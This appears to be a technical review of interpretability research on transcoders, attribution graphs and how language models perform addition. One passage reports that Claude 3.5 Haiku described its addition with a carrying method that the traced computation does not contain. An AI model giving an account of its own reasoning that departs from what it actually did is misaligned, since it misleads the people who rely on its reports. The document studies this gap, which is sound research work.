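Each feature $i$ has an encoder vector $e_i$, a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ that determines what activates it, and a decoder vector $d_i$, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ that determines what it adds to the residual stream. Training penalises the squared difference between the reconstructed output and the MLP's output, and it keeps most features at zero by also penalising their total activation.

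The residual stream carries the output of one transcoder to the next unchanged. Leaving out the rescaling by layer norm, feature $i$ therefore contributes

$$a_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

to the input of feature $j$ in a later layer. The first factor depends on the prompt. The second is a fixed number that a researcher can calculate from the weights. If it is 0.5, the first feature contributes 2 when its activation is 4 and 5 when its activation is 10, in any sentence.

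A transcoder has the same form as an MLP, with one nonlinearity between two matrices. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) explains that a transcoder helps because its nonlinearity is inside nodes that people can interpret, instead of in neurons that lie between them. The nonlinearity still matters, because feature $j$ becomes active only if its contributions add up to more than zero. A fixed link therefore does not guarantee a fixed effect, since other features may lower the total.

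Links can also pass through attention heads, in which case the contribution is multiplied by the share of attention and by the head's OV matrix, which is also fixed. Dunefsky and colleagues take the attention pattern as given, so their graphs show what a head moves but not why it attends where it does.

Ge and colleagues traced how a simple feature in GPT-2 small, one that is active inside square brackets, gets its activation. In "[1 1 1 [2] 3]", a feature for the opening bracket activates the inside-bracket feature, mostly through head 1.1. At "3", the opening-bracket feature contributes 314% of the final activation. The share can exceed 100% because a feature for the closing bracket contributes a large negative amount through the same head. Together, the two contributions roughly track how deeply the text is nested.

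Because all links are linear once the attention pattern is fixed, the contributions from the starting nodes add up exactly to the activation under study. Ge and colleagues can therefore score a circuit without ablation, which avoids the self-repair that complicates ablation tests. But the sum is exact only for the model with transcoders in place of its MLPs, and it does not show that the original MLPs compute their output the same way.

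Dunefsky and colleagues replaced one MLP with its transcoder and measured how much the prediction error increased. In three models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders did at least as well as SAEs with the same number of active features. The researchers tuned the learning rate only for transcoders, which may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage. In a blind comparison of 50 features of each kind, they found 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable, so the linear links do not seem to make features harder to understand.

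Dunefsky and colleagues also tested whether they could use the links to work out what several features in GPT-2 small respond to, without reading any text that activates them. They could look at activations, links and the vocabulary tokens that most directly activate features in the first layer. One of those early features, for example, responded most to "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", the endings of Eastern European surnames. A feature in the ninth layer received input from features for semicolons, surnames, years and an opening parenthesis, so they guessed that it responds to semicolons in academic citations. The texts that activated it most included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

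### Greater-than with transcoder features

The original analysis of the greater-than circuit did not explain what activates each neuron of MLP 10 for the right start years. Dunefsky and colleagues studied the task again, using a transcoder for this MLP and all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17".

The important features in MLP 10 received their input through head 9.1, the same route that patching had found. Dunefsky and colleagues then followed the fixed links back through this head to features in the first layer, and found that these respond most strongly to two-digit numbers. Only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary are two-digit numbers, so this is unlikely to be a coincidence.

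The three features whose activation varied most across the prompts each respond to start years in a certain range. Each raises the logits of years after its range and lowers those of years before it. The effects of such features can add up to produce the comparison, much as the neurons' effects do, but here the weights also indicate which years activate each feature.

Dunefsky and colleagues also ranked features and neurons by how much they varied across the prompts, and ablated all but the top few. When they kept fewer than 24, the features performed better than the same number of neurons. Adding the 24th feature caused a sharp drop in performance, because it raises all years about equally. They also report results without this feature, which look better, but they chose to exclude it after seeing the drop.

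Even the full transcoder did not match the original MLP on this task, so its features miss some of the comparison between years. The analysis also covers only MLP 10, although MLPs 9 and 11 promote later years too. Separate transcoders would represent this shared work with separate features in each layer. Cross-layer transcoders can reduce this repetition by letting one feature write to several layers. A transcoder is also trained only to match the MLP's output, so the 3,072 neurons of MLP 10 could produce the same preference for later years through a different computation.

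## How an attribution graph is built and read

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic trained cross-layer transcoders and used the transcoders' features to draw attribution graphs. An attribution graph shows, for one prompt, how strongly each active feature directly affects later features and the output. The researchers applied the method to 18L, a small research model with 18 layers, and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models.

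### The cross-layer transcoder

Each feature of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Let $x^{\ell}$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $y^{\ell}$ the output of the MLP there, and $a^{\ell}$ the activations of the features that read at that layer. The encoder computes the activations, and the decoder uses them to produce $\hat{y}^{\ell}$, an approximation of $y^{\ell}$:

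$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

JumpReLU returns zero for any value below a threshold and leaves higher values unchanged. The approximation for layer 5, for example, sums contributions from the features of layers 1 to 5. A feature has one encoder vector but a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to. In 18L, which has 17 MLPs, a feature that reads at the first MLP has 17 decoder vectors, and a feature that reads at the last has one.

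Training minimises the sum of two terms:

$$\sum_{\ell} \left\|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\right\|^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\left(c\, \|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\, a_i^{\ell}\right).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second keeps the features sparse. The function tanh rises quickly from zero and then levels off at 1, so a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, and the term roughly counts the active features. The factor $\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|$ is the length of the single vector formed by joining all the feature's decoder vectors. Without it, training could avoid the penalty by making activations tiny and decoder vectors long. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the sparsity term, and $c$ sets how soon tanh levels off. Neither term rewards features for being understandable or for following the same steps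 as the original MLPs.

The largest CLTs gave these averages:

| Model | Features | Reconstruction error | Active features per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18L | 10 million | 11.5% | 88 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 21.7% | 235 |

### The replacement model and its local version

The replacement model is the original model with the CLT substituted for all the MLPs. Its attention heads work as usual, but the CLT approximates each MLP's output. Errors can build up because features in later layers receive a residual stream distorted by earlier approximations, and the CLT was never trained on such inputs.

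With the largest CLT, the replacement model's top token matched 18L's on 50% of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues chose prompts that 18L completes correctly but with less than 80% confidence. This excludes both easy tokens and 18L's mistakes, so the 50% figure does not apply to ordinary text.

A model that disagrees with the original half of the time is a poor guide to any particular output. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model, which *Circuit Tracing* defines by three changes to the original:

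1. CLT features take the place of the MLPs.
2. The attention patterns, and the numbers by which layer norm divides the residual stream, stay fixed at the values they had when the original model ran on this prompt.
3. At every layer and token position, an error term adds the difference between the real MLP output and the CLT's approximation.

All activations and logits now match the original model's exactly. The error terms guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the features are good. A CLT with random features would match too, with larger error terms. The match holds for only one input because the error terms are specific to it, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and may diverge from it elsewhere.

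### Linear edges

Fixing these values makes the computation between one feature and the next linear, because attention and layer norm only multiply by constants and the MLPs have been removed. The only remaining nonlinearity is the threshold inside each feature.

The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is the source's activation times a virtual weight:

$$E_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(d_s^{\,\ell}\right)^{T} J_{\ell}\; e_t.$$

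Here $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the source's decoder vector for layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector. The matrix $J_{\ell}$ combines all the routes from source to target, which run along the residual stream, through frozen attention heads, or through both. The weight is "virtual" because the original model stores no such number. Dunefsky and colleagues had used the same product of an activation and a fixed link. The main additions are the sum over layers and the error terms.

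Suppose a feature in layer 3 has an activation of 2. Its decoder vectors for layers 3, 4 and 5 have dot products of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.1 with the encoder vector of a feature in layer 6 at the same token position. Leaving aside attention and normalisation, the virtual weight is 0.7 and the edge is 1.4. The target's total input is the sum of all its incoming edges,

$$h_t = \sum_s E_{s \to t},$$

and the target is active if this exceeds its threshold.

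A graph has four kinds of node. The input nodes are the tokens of the prompt. The intermediate nodes are the active features, each at a particular token position. The output nodes are the most likely next tokens, and the graph includes enough of them to cover 95% of the probability, up to a limit of ten. The fourth kind is the error node, and there is one for every layer and token position. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph explains them.

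One backward pass through the frozen model gives all the edges into one target node, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of active features. For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues start at the output and trace back only from the most influential nodes, treating unexplored nodes as errors.

### Influence and pruning

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To decide which parts matter, Ameisen and colleagues measure each node's influence on the output over all paths, direct and indirect. They first take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the total going into its target:

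$$A_{ts} = \frac{|E_{s \to t}|}{\sum_u |E_{u \to t}|}.$$

Each entry of the matrix $A$ is then the share of a target's input that comes directly from one source. The strength of a longer path is the product of the shares along it. The entries of $A^2$ add up all paths of two edges, those of $A^3$ all paths of three edges, and so on. The total influence is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I,$$

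where $I$ is the identity matrix. The series ends after finitely many terms because edges only run forwards through the model.

Take a chain in which a token activates feature 1, feature 1 activates feature 2, and feature 2 raises a logit. The logit receives 3 from feature 2 and 1 from an error node. Feature 2 receives 4 from feature 1 and 1 from another error node, and feature 1 gets all its input from the token. After normalisation, feature 2 supplies 0.75 of the logit's input, and feature 1 supplies 0.8 of feature 2's. The logit's input therefore goes back to these origins:

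| Origin | Path | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Token | through features 1 and 2 | 1 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60 |
| Error at feature 2 | through feature 2 | 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 |
| Error at the logit | direct | 0.25 |

The token's 0.60 is also the graph's replacement score, the share of influence on the output that starts at tokens rather than error nodes. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Cross-Layer TopK* that every path traced back from the output ends at a token or an error node, so the token and error shares add up to 1.

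The graph completeness score is more lenient. For each node, it takes the fraction of direct input that comes from something other than an error node, then averages these fractions, weighting each node by its influence on the output. In the chain, the fractions are 0.75 for the logit, 0.8 for feature 2 and 1 for feature 1. If the logit has a weight of 1 and the features are weighted by their influences, 0.75 for feature 2 and 0.6 for feature 1, the score is 0.83. Wang and colleagues use "completeness" to mean that a circuit contains everything the model uses, which this score does not test.

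Neither score accounts for sign, so both would stay the same if the error node lowered the logit by 1 instead of raising it by 1. A node with high influence may therefore lower the output logit or largely cancel another node's effect.

Pruning uses the influence values in two steps. The algorithm ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones until they make up about 80% of the total, then does the same for the remaining edges with a limit of about 98%. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges, at a cost of about 20% of the explained behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues call the limits arbitrary. For one prompt, which asks for the end of the acronym "IASG", different node limits gave these graphs:

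| Node limit | Nodes left | Graph completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning can also remove error nodes. Under the published pseudocode, a limit of 0.9 would remove both error nodes from the toy chain and leave an unbroken line from the token to the logit. A reader who sees only the pruned graph cannot tell that 40% of the influence came from errors. The replacement score would still be 0.6, because Ameisen and colleagues count everything they removed as error when they score a pruned graph.

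### An acronym, step by step

The main worked example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which 18L continues with "DAG" at 99% probability. The organisation is fictional, so the model probably has to build the acronym from the words.

To read the graph, Ameisen and colleagues first label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it, the tokens it promotes and the features it is connected to. Features in early layers are often easy to label. One, for example, is active on "digital" and related words such as "digitize". Many features in late layers promote a particular token. One of these is active on word fragments that come just before "dag", as in the surname Mesdag and the Swedish Riksdag. It promotes "dag" more than any other token, so they label it "say DAG", even though most of its examples don't involve acronyms. Features in the middle layers are more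 abstract and harder to label. One is active on the first letter or two of an unfinished acronym after an opening parenthesis.

Several features often have the same function on a given prompt. Three features respond to "Digital", each preferring different capitalisation or contexts, but all that matters here is that the word starts with D. All three have positive edges to the same later nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues group them into one supernode. The simplified graph has three main steps:

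1. Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features that promote the matching initial in the right place.
2. The features for D and A activate features that promote "DA".
3. Together with the features for G, these activate "say DAG", which raises the logit.

Each word's features also have direct edges to the logit through attention heads. Other features represent that an acronym is in progress and that the N is already there. "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the heads attend, which the graph doesn't show because the attention patterns are frozen.

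The full graph is less tidy than the three-step account. The two strongest inputs to one of the "say DA" features come from a "digital" feature (0.098) and an "analyses" feature (0.083), but the third strongest comes from an error node (0.071), followed by dozens of smaller ones. The three-step account leaves out the largest single input to the "say DAG" feature, which is negative (−0.153) and comes from a feature for an "n" at the start of a word.

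In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues tested the account by intervening on the original model. They recorded the output of every MLP on the prompt and ran the model again. Up to a chosen layer, they replaced each MLP's output with the recorded one plus a change along the decoder vectors of the features under study. Later MLPs ran normally, and the attention patterns stayed fixed throughout. Reversing the activations of the "Group" supernode this way cut the probability of "DAG" from 99% to 1%. The most likely output became "ADA" at 85%, followed by "DAM" and "DAN". The model kept "DA" and lost the G, as the graph predicts.

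Some of the other results are less impressive than they look. With attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on the next follows almost automatically from the linear construction, so suppressing "Group" predictably suppresses the features for G too. The effects on later steps are more informative because they depend on what the real MLPs do. For each supernode, Ameisen and colleagues also chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. Suppressing the supernode for a second letter A, which contains one feature, had a minor effect on the logit until they increased the strength from −1 to −5.

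A more specific prediction from the graph did hold up. The "Analytics" features reach the logit mainly through features in layer 13 and later. If an intervention also fixes the MLP outputs in those layers, the later features cannot pass on the change, so the intervention should have less effect. Interventions that stopped before these layers worked best.

A second example, "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", has two parallel routes. The words "plays" and "sport" activate features that promote sports in general, while features for Michael Jordan promote basketball. Suppressing either group had a large effect on the "basketball" logit and a smaller effect on the other group, as expected for parallel routes. The Michael Jordan group includes features that also respond to unrelated things, one of them more strongly to "synergy" than to Jordan. Ameisen and colleagues kept these features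 because they contribute to this answer, so a supernode's label describes only its function on a given prompt.

### Comparison with per-layer transcoders

Researchers can build attribution graphs from a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), from one transcoder per layer, or even from neurons. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced an open-source library for building them, Circuit Tracer. According to Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen, the library first used per-layer transcoders and only later added support for CLTs.

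On average, CLTs gave better graphs for 18L. Across a set of 260 prompts, they had higher replacement and completeness scores than per-layer transcoders, and more of the influence travelled along short paths. The exact numbers that accompany this comparison, however, come from individual graphs:

| Measure | CLT | Per-layer | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 | an analogy about capitals |
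| Graph completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 | "Examiner interviews are available via" |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 | same |

These figures illustrate the difference but do not measure its typical size. They also show that two graphs can have almost the same completeness score but very different replacement scores. Errors compound along a path. If every node gets 80% of its input from non-error nodes, a path with two steps keeps 64% of the influence, and a path with four keeps 41%.

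CLTs shorten paths mainly where a model represents the same thing in successive layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from per-layer transcoders contains a path of seven consecutive features that all represent Copenhagen. Some repetition like this is expected because the residual stream tends to grow from layer to layer, so a model has to keep amplifying an early signal to stop later ones from drowning it out. The CLT replaces the chain with features in layer 1 that write to all the later layers.

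This makes the graph easier to read and removes the risk that one missing feature breaks the chain, but it may also make the graph less accurate. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activate a feature for Denmark, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. The CLT graph shows none of this, though the original model may work this way.

Papers on later CLTs report actual averages. Zhuo and colleagues trained a CLT for the open model Qwen3-8B-Base and measured a replacement score of 0.617 and a completeness score of 0.902 over 100 prompts. Their CLT had 360 active features per token and left 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports replacement and completeness scores of about 0.8 and 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. These higher scores do not show that the CLTs are better, because the models are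 different sizes and Zhuo and colleagues left out prompts whose next token was easy to predict.

Better reconstruction does not always raise the replacement score, either. In another comparison by Zhuo and colleagues, a CLT with 452 active features per token left 32% of the variance unexplained and scored 0.589, while one with 360 left 28% unexplained and scored 0.577. More active features give influence more paths that avoid the error nodes. The middle layers were the hardest to reconstruct. When every layer had the same number of active features, over 40% of the variance in layers 15 to 19 of the model's 36 remained unexplained, so the gaps in a graph are likely to be concentrated there.

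### What does not appear in the graph

An error node shows how much is missing at a particular point but not what, which sometimes hides the whole explanation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused it. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the features behind the refusal back to anything in the request. The CLT had probably been trained on little text of this kind. Unusual prompts like this are among those a safety researcher would most want to understand.

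An attribution graph contains only active features, so it gives no sign of suppressed ones, even when the model's answer depends on their staying inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, has "can't answer" features that are suppressed by features for well-known people. When the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are absent from the graph, although their suppression is part of the reason it answers. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and focusing on features active on at least one of the two. Researchers can add an inactive feature to a graph once they suspect it matters, but there are tens of millions to choose from.

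### Features that are too specific

Even the active features may not match the concepts a researcher has in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. In the smallest CLT, which has 300,000 features, the most general "during" feature was active on six of the prompts. In the largest CLT, almost half of the "during" features were active on only one.

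Each feature may represent something sensible, such as a particular kind of context in which "during" comes next. But there is a trade-off, because larger CLTs reconstruct more of the model but also split its concepts more finely. A general feature can also be inactive on cases that more specific features cover. For example, a feature for American cities might not activate on New York and Los Angeles.

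To work around this, Ameisen and colleagues group features by hand into supernodes. Depending on the claim they want to illustrate, they group features that activate on similar texts or features that have similar edges. They tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce this manual work. Human judgement is still common, however. For example, *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) relies on human experts to turn its graphs into circuits.

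Grouping features by hand is slow, and it makes prompts hard to compare, because the "during" supernode on one prompt may share no features with the one on the next. It also leaves the diagrams people usually see without a score, because the replacement and completeness scores apply to the full or pruned graph. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure how much of the output their supernode diagrams explain, since the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that indicate that a prompt is a maths problem.

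### Weights that do not depend on the prompt

One might hope to avoid these problems by studying the connections between features directly, without any prompt. Part of each virtual weight is indeed the same everywhere. If a feature's output reaches a later feature along the residual stream alone, without passing through attention heads, the strength of the link is

$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_s^{\,\ell}\Big) \cdot e_t.$$

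These global weights could in principle form a wiring diagram for the whole replacement model, but most of them are hard to interpret because of interference. Millions of features share one residual stream, so nearly every pair overlaps somewhat, including pairs that are never active together. The weights between those pairs have no effect on the model's behavior. For example, one feature in 18L promotes the names of games, but many of its largest weights connect it to features for unrelated topics such as peptides, car design and oil refinement. In a sample of 1,000 features, a significant proportion of even the largest positive weights linked features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens of text.

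Ameisen and colleagues tried to filter out interference by taking into account how features behave on real text. For a source $i$ and a target $j$, they calculate

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\; V_{ij},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many tokens. The fraction is the source's average activation, weighted by how active the target is. A weight of 2 between features that are never active together becomes 0, while a weight of 0.1 becomes 3 if the fraction is 30. For the game feature, the top connections now included Texas Hold'em, billiards, bingo and board games.

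The second calculation also shows the weakness of the method. A tiny weight can reach the top of the list because two features often occur together, even if one has little effect on the other. If a source reliably keeps its target inactive, the two are never active together, so the formula sets their connection to zero and misses the inhibition. The method also omits links that pass through attention heads. Ameisen and colleagues had more success when they kept the raw weights but considered only the features that are active when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers below 100. There are only 10,000 such sums, so they could check each feature's response to all of them, and most of the connections between these features made sense.

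## How language models add two numbers

Addition suits attribution graphs because the answer is easy to check and researchers can test each feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They can also compare the graph with accounts from other groups, who have studied addition through single neurons and the geometry of number representations.

### Tracing 36 + 59

Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and traced how it reached the answer, 95. To label the features, they plotted each feature's activity at the equals sign on a grid with one number on each axis. A feature that responds to a particular sum appears as a diagonal line, and one that responds to the last digits of both numbers appears as evenly spaced dots.

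Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, label the main steps as follows:

| | Operand features | Combination | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last digit | ends in 6, ends in 9 | a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 | sum ends in 5 |
| Approximate size | near 36, near 60 | a number near 36 plus one near 60 | sum is near 92 |

Two paths estimate the sum's size, one more precisely than the other. The last digit alone would allow 85, 95 or 105, and the size alone would allow any number around 92. Only one number ending in 5 lies within five of 92, so the last digit and the size together give 95. In this account, no step carries a 1 from the units to the tens, because the size estimate already puts the sum in the nineties.

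### Why a lookup step is necessary

Ameisen and colleagues call the features in the "combination" column lookup-table features, because each one acts like an entry in a memorised addition table. A short proof shows that the model cannot skip this step and detect a sum directly from the operands.

A feature adds up its inputs and is active if the total exceeds a threshold $\theta$. If it reads the two numbers directly, its total is $u(x, y) = p(x) + q(y)$, with one term for each number. It follows that

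$$u(1,4) + u(2,3) = p(1) + q(4) + p(2) + q(3) = u(1,3) + u(2,4).$$

Suppose the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Both terms on the left then exceed $\theta$, so the right side exceeds $2\theta$, and at least one of its terms must exceed $\theta$. The feature is therefore also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, whose sums are 4 and 6, so no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step. A feature can detect the single entry 1 + 4, because its threshold can be high enough to require both numbers. A later feature can then combine all the entries that give 5.

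The proof applies to both transcoder features and ordinary neurons, so any transcoder that reproduces addition needs some intermediate step. The lookup features are therefore weak evidence that the original MLPs store a table.

### Testing the graph

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activations of one group of features at a time in the original model. Suppressing either operand's last-digit features weakened the whole last-digit path and left the size path mostly intact. Suppressing the size features did the opposite.

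The answers were harder to interpret. With "ends in 6" suppressed, the model confidently answered 98, as if it had added the remaining 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. That pattern predicts 92 when "ends in 9" is suppressed, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against drawing much from such digits, because the intervention gives features negative values, which they never have in normal use, and this may affect which wrong digit comes out. Both results still support separate paths, because the tens digit stayed the same while the last digit changed. Suppressing the lookup features for 6 and 9 spread the answer over a range of about five numbers, roughly as expected if only the size estimate were left.

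A graph for one sum might not apply to others, but a map of the fixed weights between Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition features shows the same pattern across sums. The map covers every feature active on at least ten of the 10,000 sums, and an interactive version for 18L covers 2,931 features. Operand features feed lookup features, which feed sum features. Lookup features also promote matching answers directly, and almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last few layers. The map doesn't measure how much of the model's accuracy these connections account for.

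The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that contains no explicit addition, such as a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The model can also use a sum as an intermediate result. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer "9", but features that respond to the type of expression help the model reach 27.

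### The model's own explanation

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum in ordinary conversation, then asked how it had got the answer. It described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. They traced the "95" from this conversation and found the same kinds of features as before, so the change of wording does not explain why the model's description differs from its computation.

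The model's explanation is right that it combines 6 and 9, but the graph contains no carrying step. Carrying could in principle be hidden in the error nodes or the frozen attention patterns. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a separate process. If so, its explanation repeats a typical account of how people add.

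Written steps are easier to check when they come before the answer. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) describes a test for long multiplication. Suppose a model multiplies 47 by 23 and writes the partial products 141 and 940. The experimenter changes 141 to 151 and lets the model continue. If the model writes 1,091, it is using the written steps, but if it still writes 1,081, it got the answer another way.

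### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already found a similar mixture of partial rules in single neurons. They studied how Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J add, subtract, multiply and divide, using only problems the models got right. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLPs compute the answer. This circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96.

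In each of the model's later layers, about 200 neurons (1.5%) were enough to keep faithfulness high. Many respond to simple patterns. One neuron is active on "226 − 68 =" because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to the size of one operand, to a remainder or to two identical operands. Nikankin and colleagues assigned a neuron to a heuristic if the problems that most activated it overlapped enough with those the heuristic should cover. They classified 91% of the important neurons this way.

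The model combines many heuristics, a collection called a "bag of heuristics". Each neuron supports many answers, and the model produces the correct one because it gets the most support overall. Removing all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the problems it covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered accuracy on other problems by less. Problems the model got wrong had more relevant heuristics on average than those it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a shortage of them. On the problems it got wrong, the neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support.

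However, a neuron's labels often change with the format of the problem. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* classified the neurons that Llama-3-8B shares across plain expressions, code and word problems. Averaged over the four operations, only 31% of these neurons had exactly the same labels in all three formats.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They tested all 10,000 sums on GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. They then modelled the residual stream at a number $a$ as a weighted combination of nine functions:

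$$a, \quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}, \quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100.$$

Each value of $T$ places the numbers on a circle that repeats every $T$ steps. Adding a coordinate that rises steadily with $a$ stretches the circle into a helix. On the circle for $T = 10$, the number 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. These angles add up to 540°, or 180° after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 5. On the circle for $T = 100$, the angles for 36 and 59 add up to 342°, the position of 95.

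To check that GPT-J uses this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a sum with a different first number, then replaced the activations for that number with the helix fitted for the original number. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they patched in the real activations. Patching in only the strongest directions in the activations raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial fit raised it by 3.09.

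In their account of GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the two helices to the last position. MLPs 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and MLPs 19 to 27 convert this helix into logits. With only 1% of its neurons intact and the rest mean-ablated, GPT-J still completed 80% of the prompts. Replacing the inputs to these neurons with fitted waves preserved about 75% of the performance achieved with the real inputs.

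Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, after an algorithm proposed for modular addition. Their experiments provide good evidence that a helix for the sum appears, but they could not isolate how the MLPs produce it. They suspect that the MLPs use the same trigonometric identities as the modular addition algorithm, but small networks can reach the same angles in other ways, such as the pizza algorithm.

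Periodic structure alone would be even weaker evidence. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, and even in how often each number occurs in the training text. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger period-10 signal than a comparable transformer, yet a linear classifier did no better than chance at reading the last digit from the LSTM's number embeddings. Kantamneni and Tegmark's patching experiments avoid this problem because they test what the model uses.

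### Where the accounts agree and conflict

In all three accounts, the model brings the operands to the last position, where separate components compute the size of the sum and its last digit. The two earlier accounts both cover GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so a difference in models cannot by itself explain their disagreement.

The disagreement is partly about how to describe the neurons. Nikankin and colleagues would call a neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 a heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would call it a wave with period 10. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that both descriptions can fit the same neurons. In layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons that fall into separate groups, each computing the sum for a different period. The model also uses these neurons to calculate with months, weekdays and hours.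 Asked for the month six months after August, it first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. Patching the activations from such a question into an ordinary addition prompt can make the model answer 14. However, when Feucht and colleagues set the angles of the waves directly, they had to make the signal ten times its normal size, so something besides these waves may help determine the answer.

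Other differences are more substantive. Ameisen and colleagues found features for numbers that begin with 9 or 95, which the waves do not describe well. They also describe the central step as a lookup, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark describe it as a rotation of angles. Which description is right may depend on the model's architecture. Llama models use gated neurons, which multiply two weighted sums. The proof that a lookup step is necessary doesn't cover such neurons, and in principle they could multiply sines and cosines more directly. Yet Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix for the sum had less influence in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, and they suspect the gating is the reason.

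Nikankin and colleagues also treat the models' errors as a sign that they lack a genuine algorithm. But a model using the clock algorithm would also make errors if its angles were imprecise, so accuracy cannot settle whether the models have one. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified account of arithmetic in language models as an open problem.

### Longer numbers and multiplication

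Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, studied sums of up to three digits in Llama-3-8B, which writes each answer as one token. Removing attention from layer 18 onwards left at least 99.9% of previously correct answers intact, while removing it from layer 17 onwards left almost none, so the last position already has the information it needs by layer 18. Yan also found that no single fixed direction in the residual stream represents a digit. For example, a change that edits the tens digit when the hundreds digit is 4 usually fails with another hundreds digit unless one first rotates it by a learned amount.

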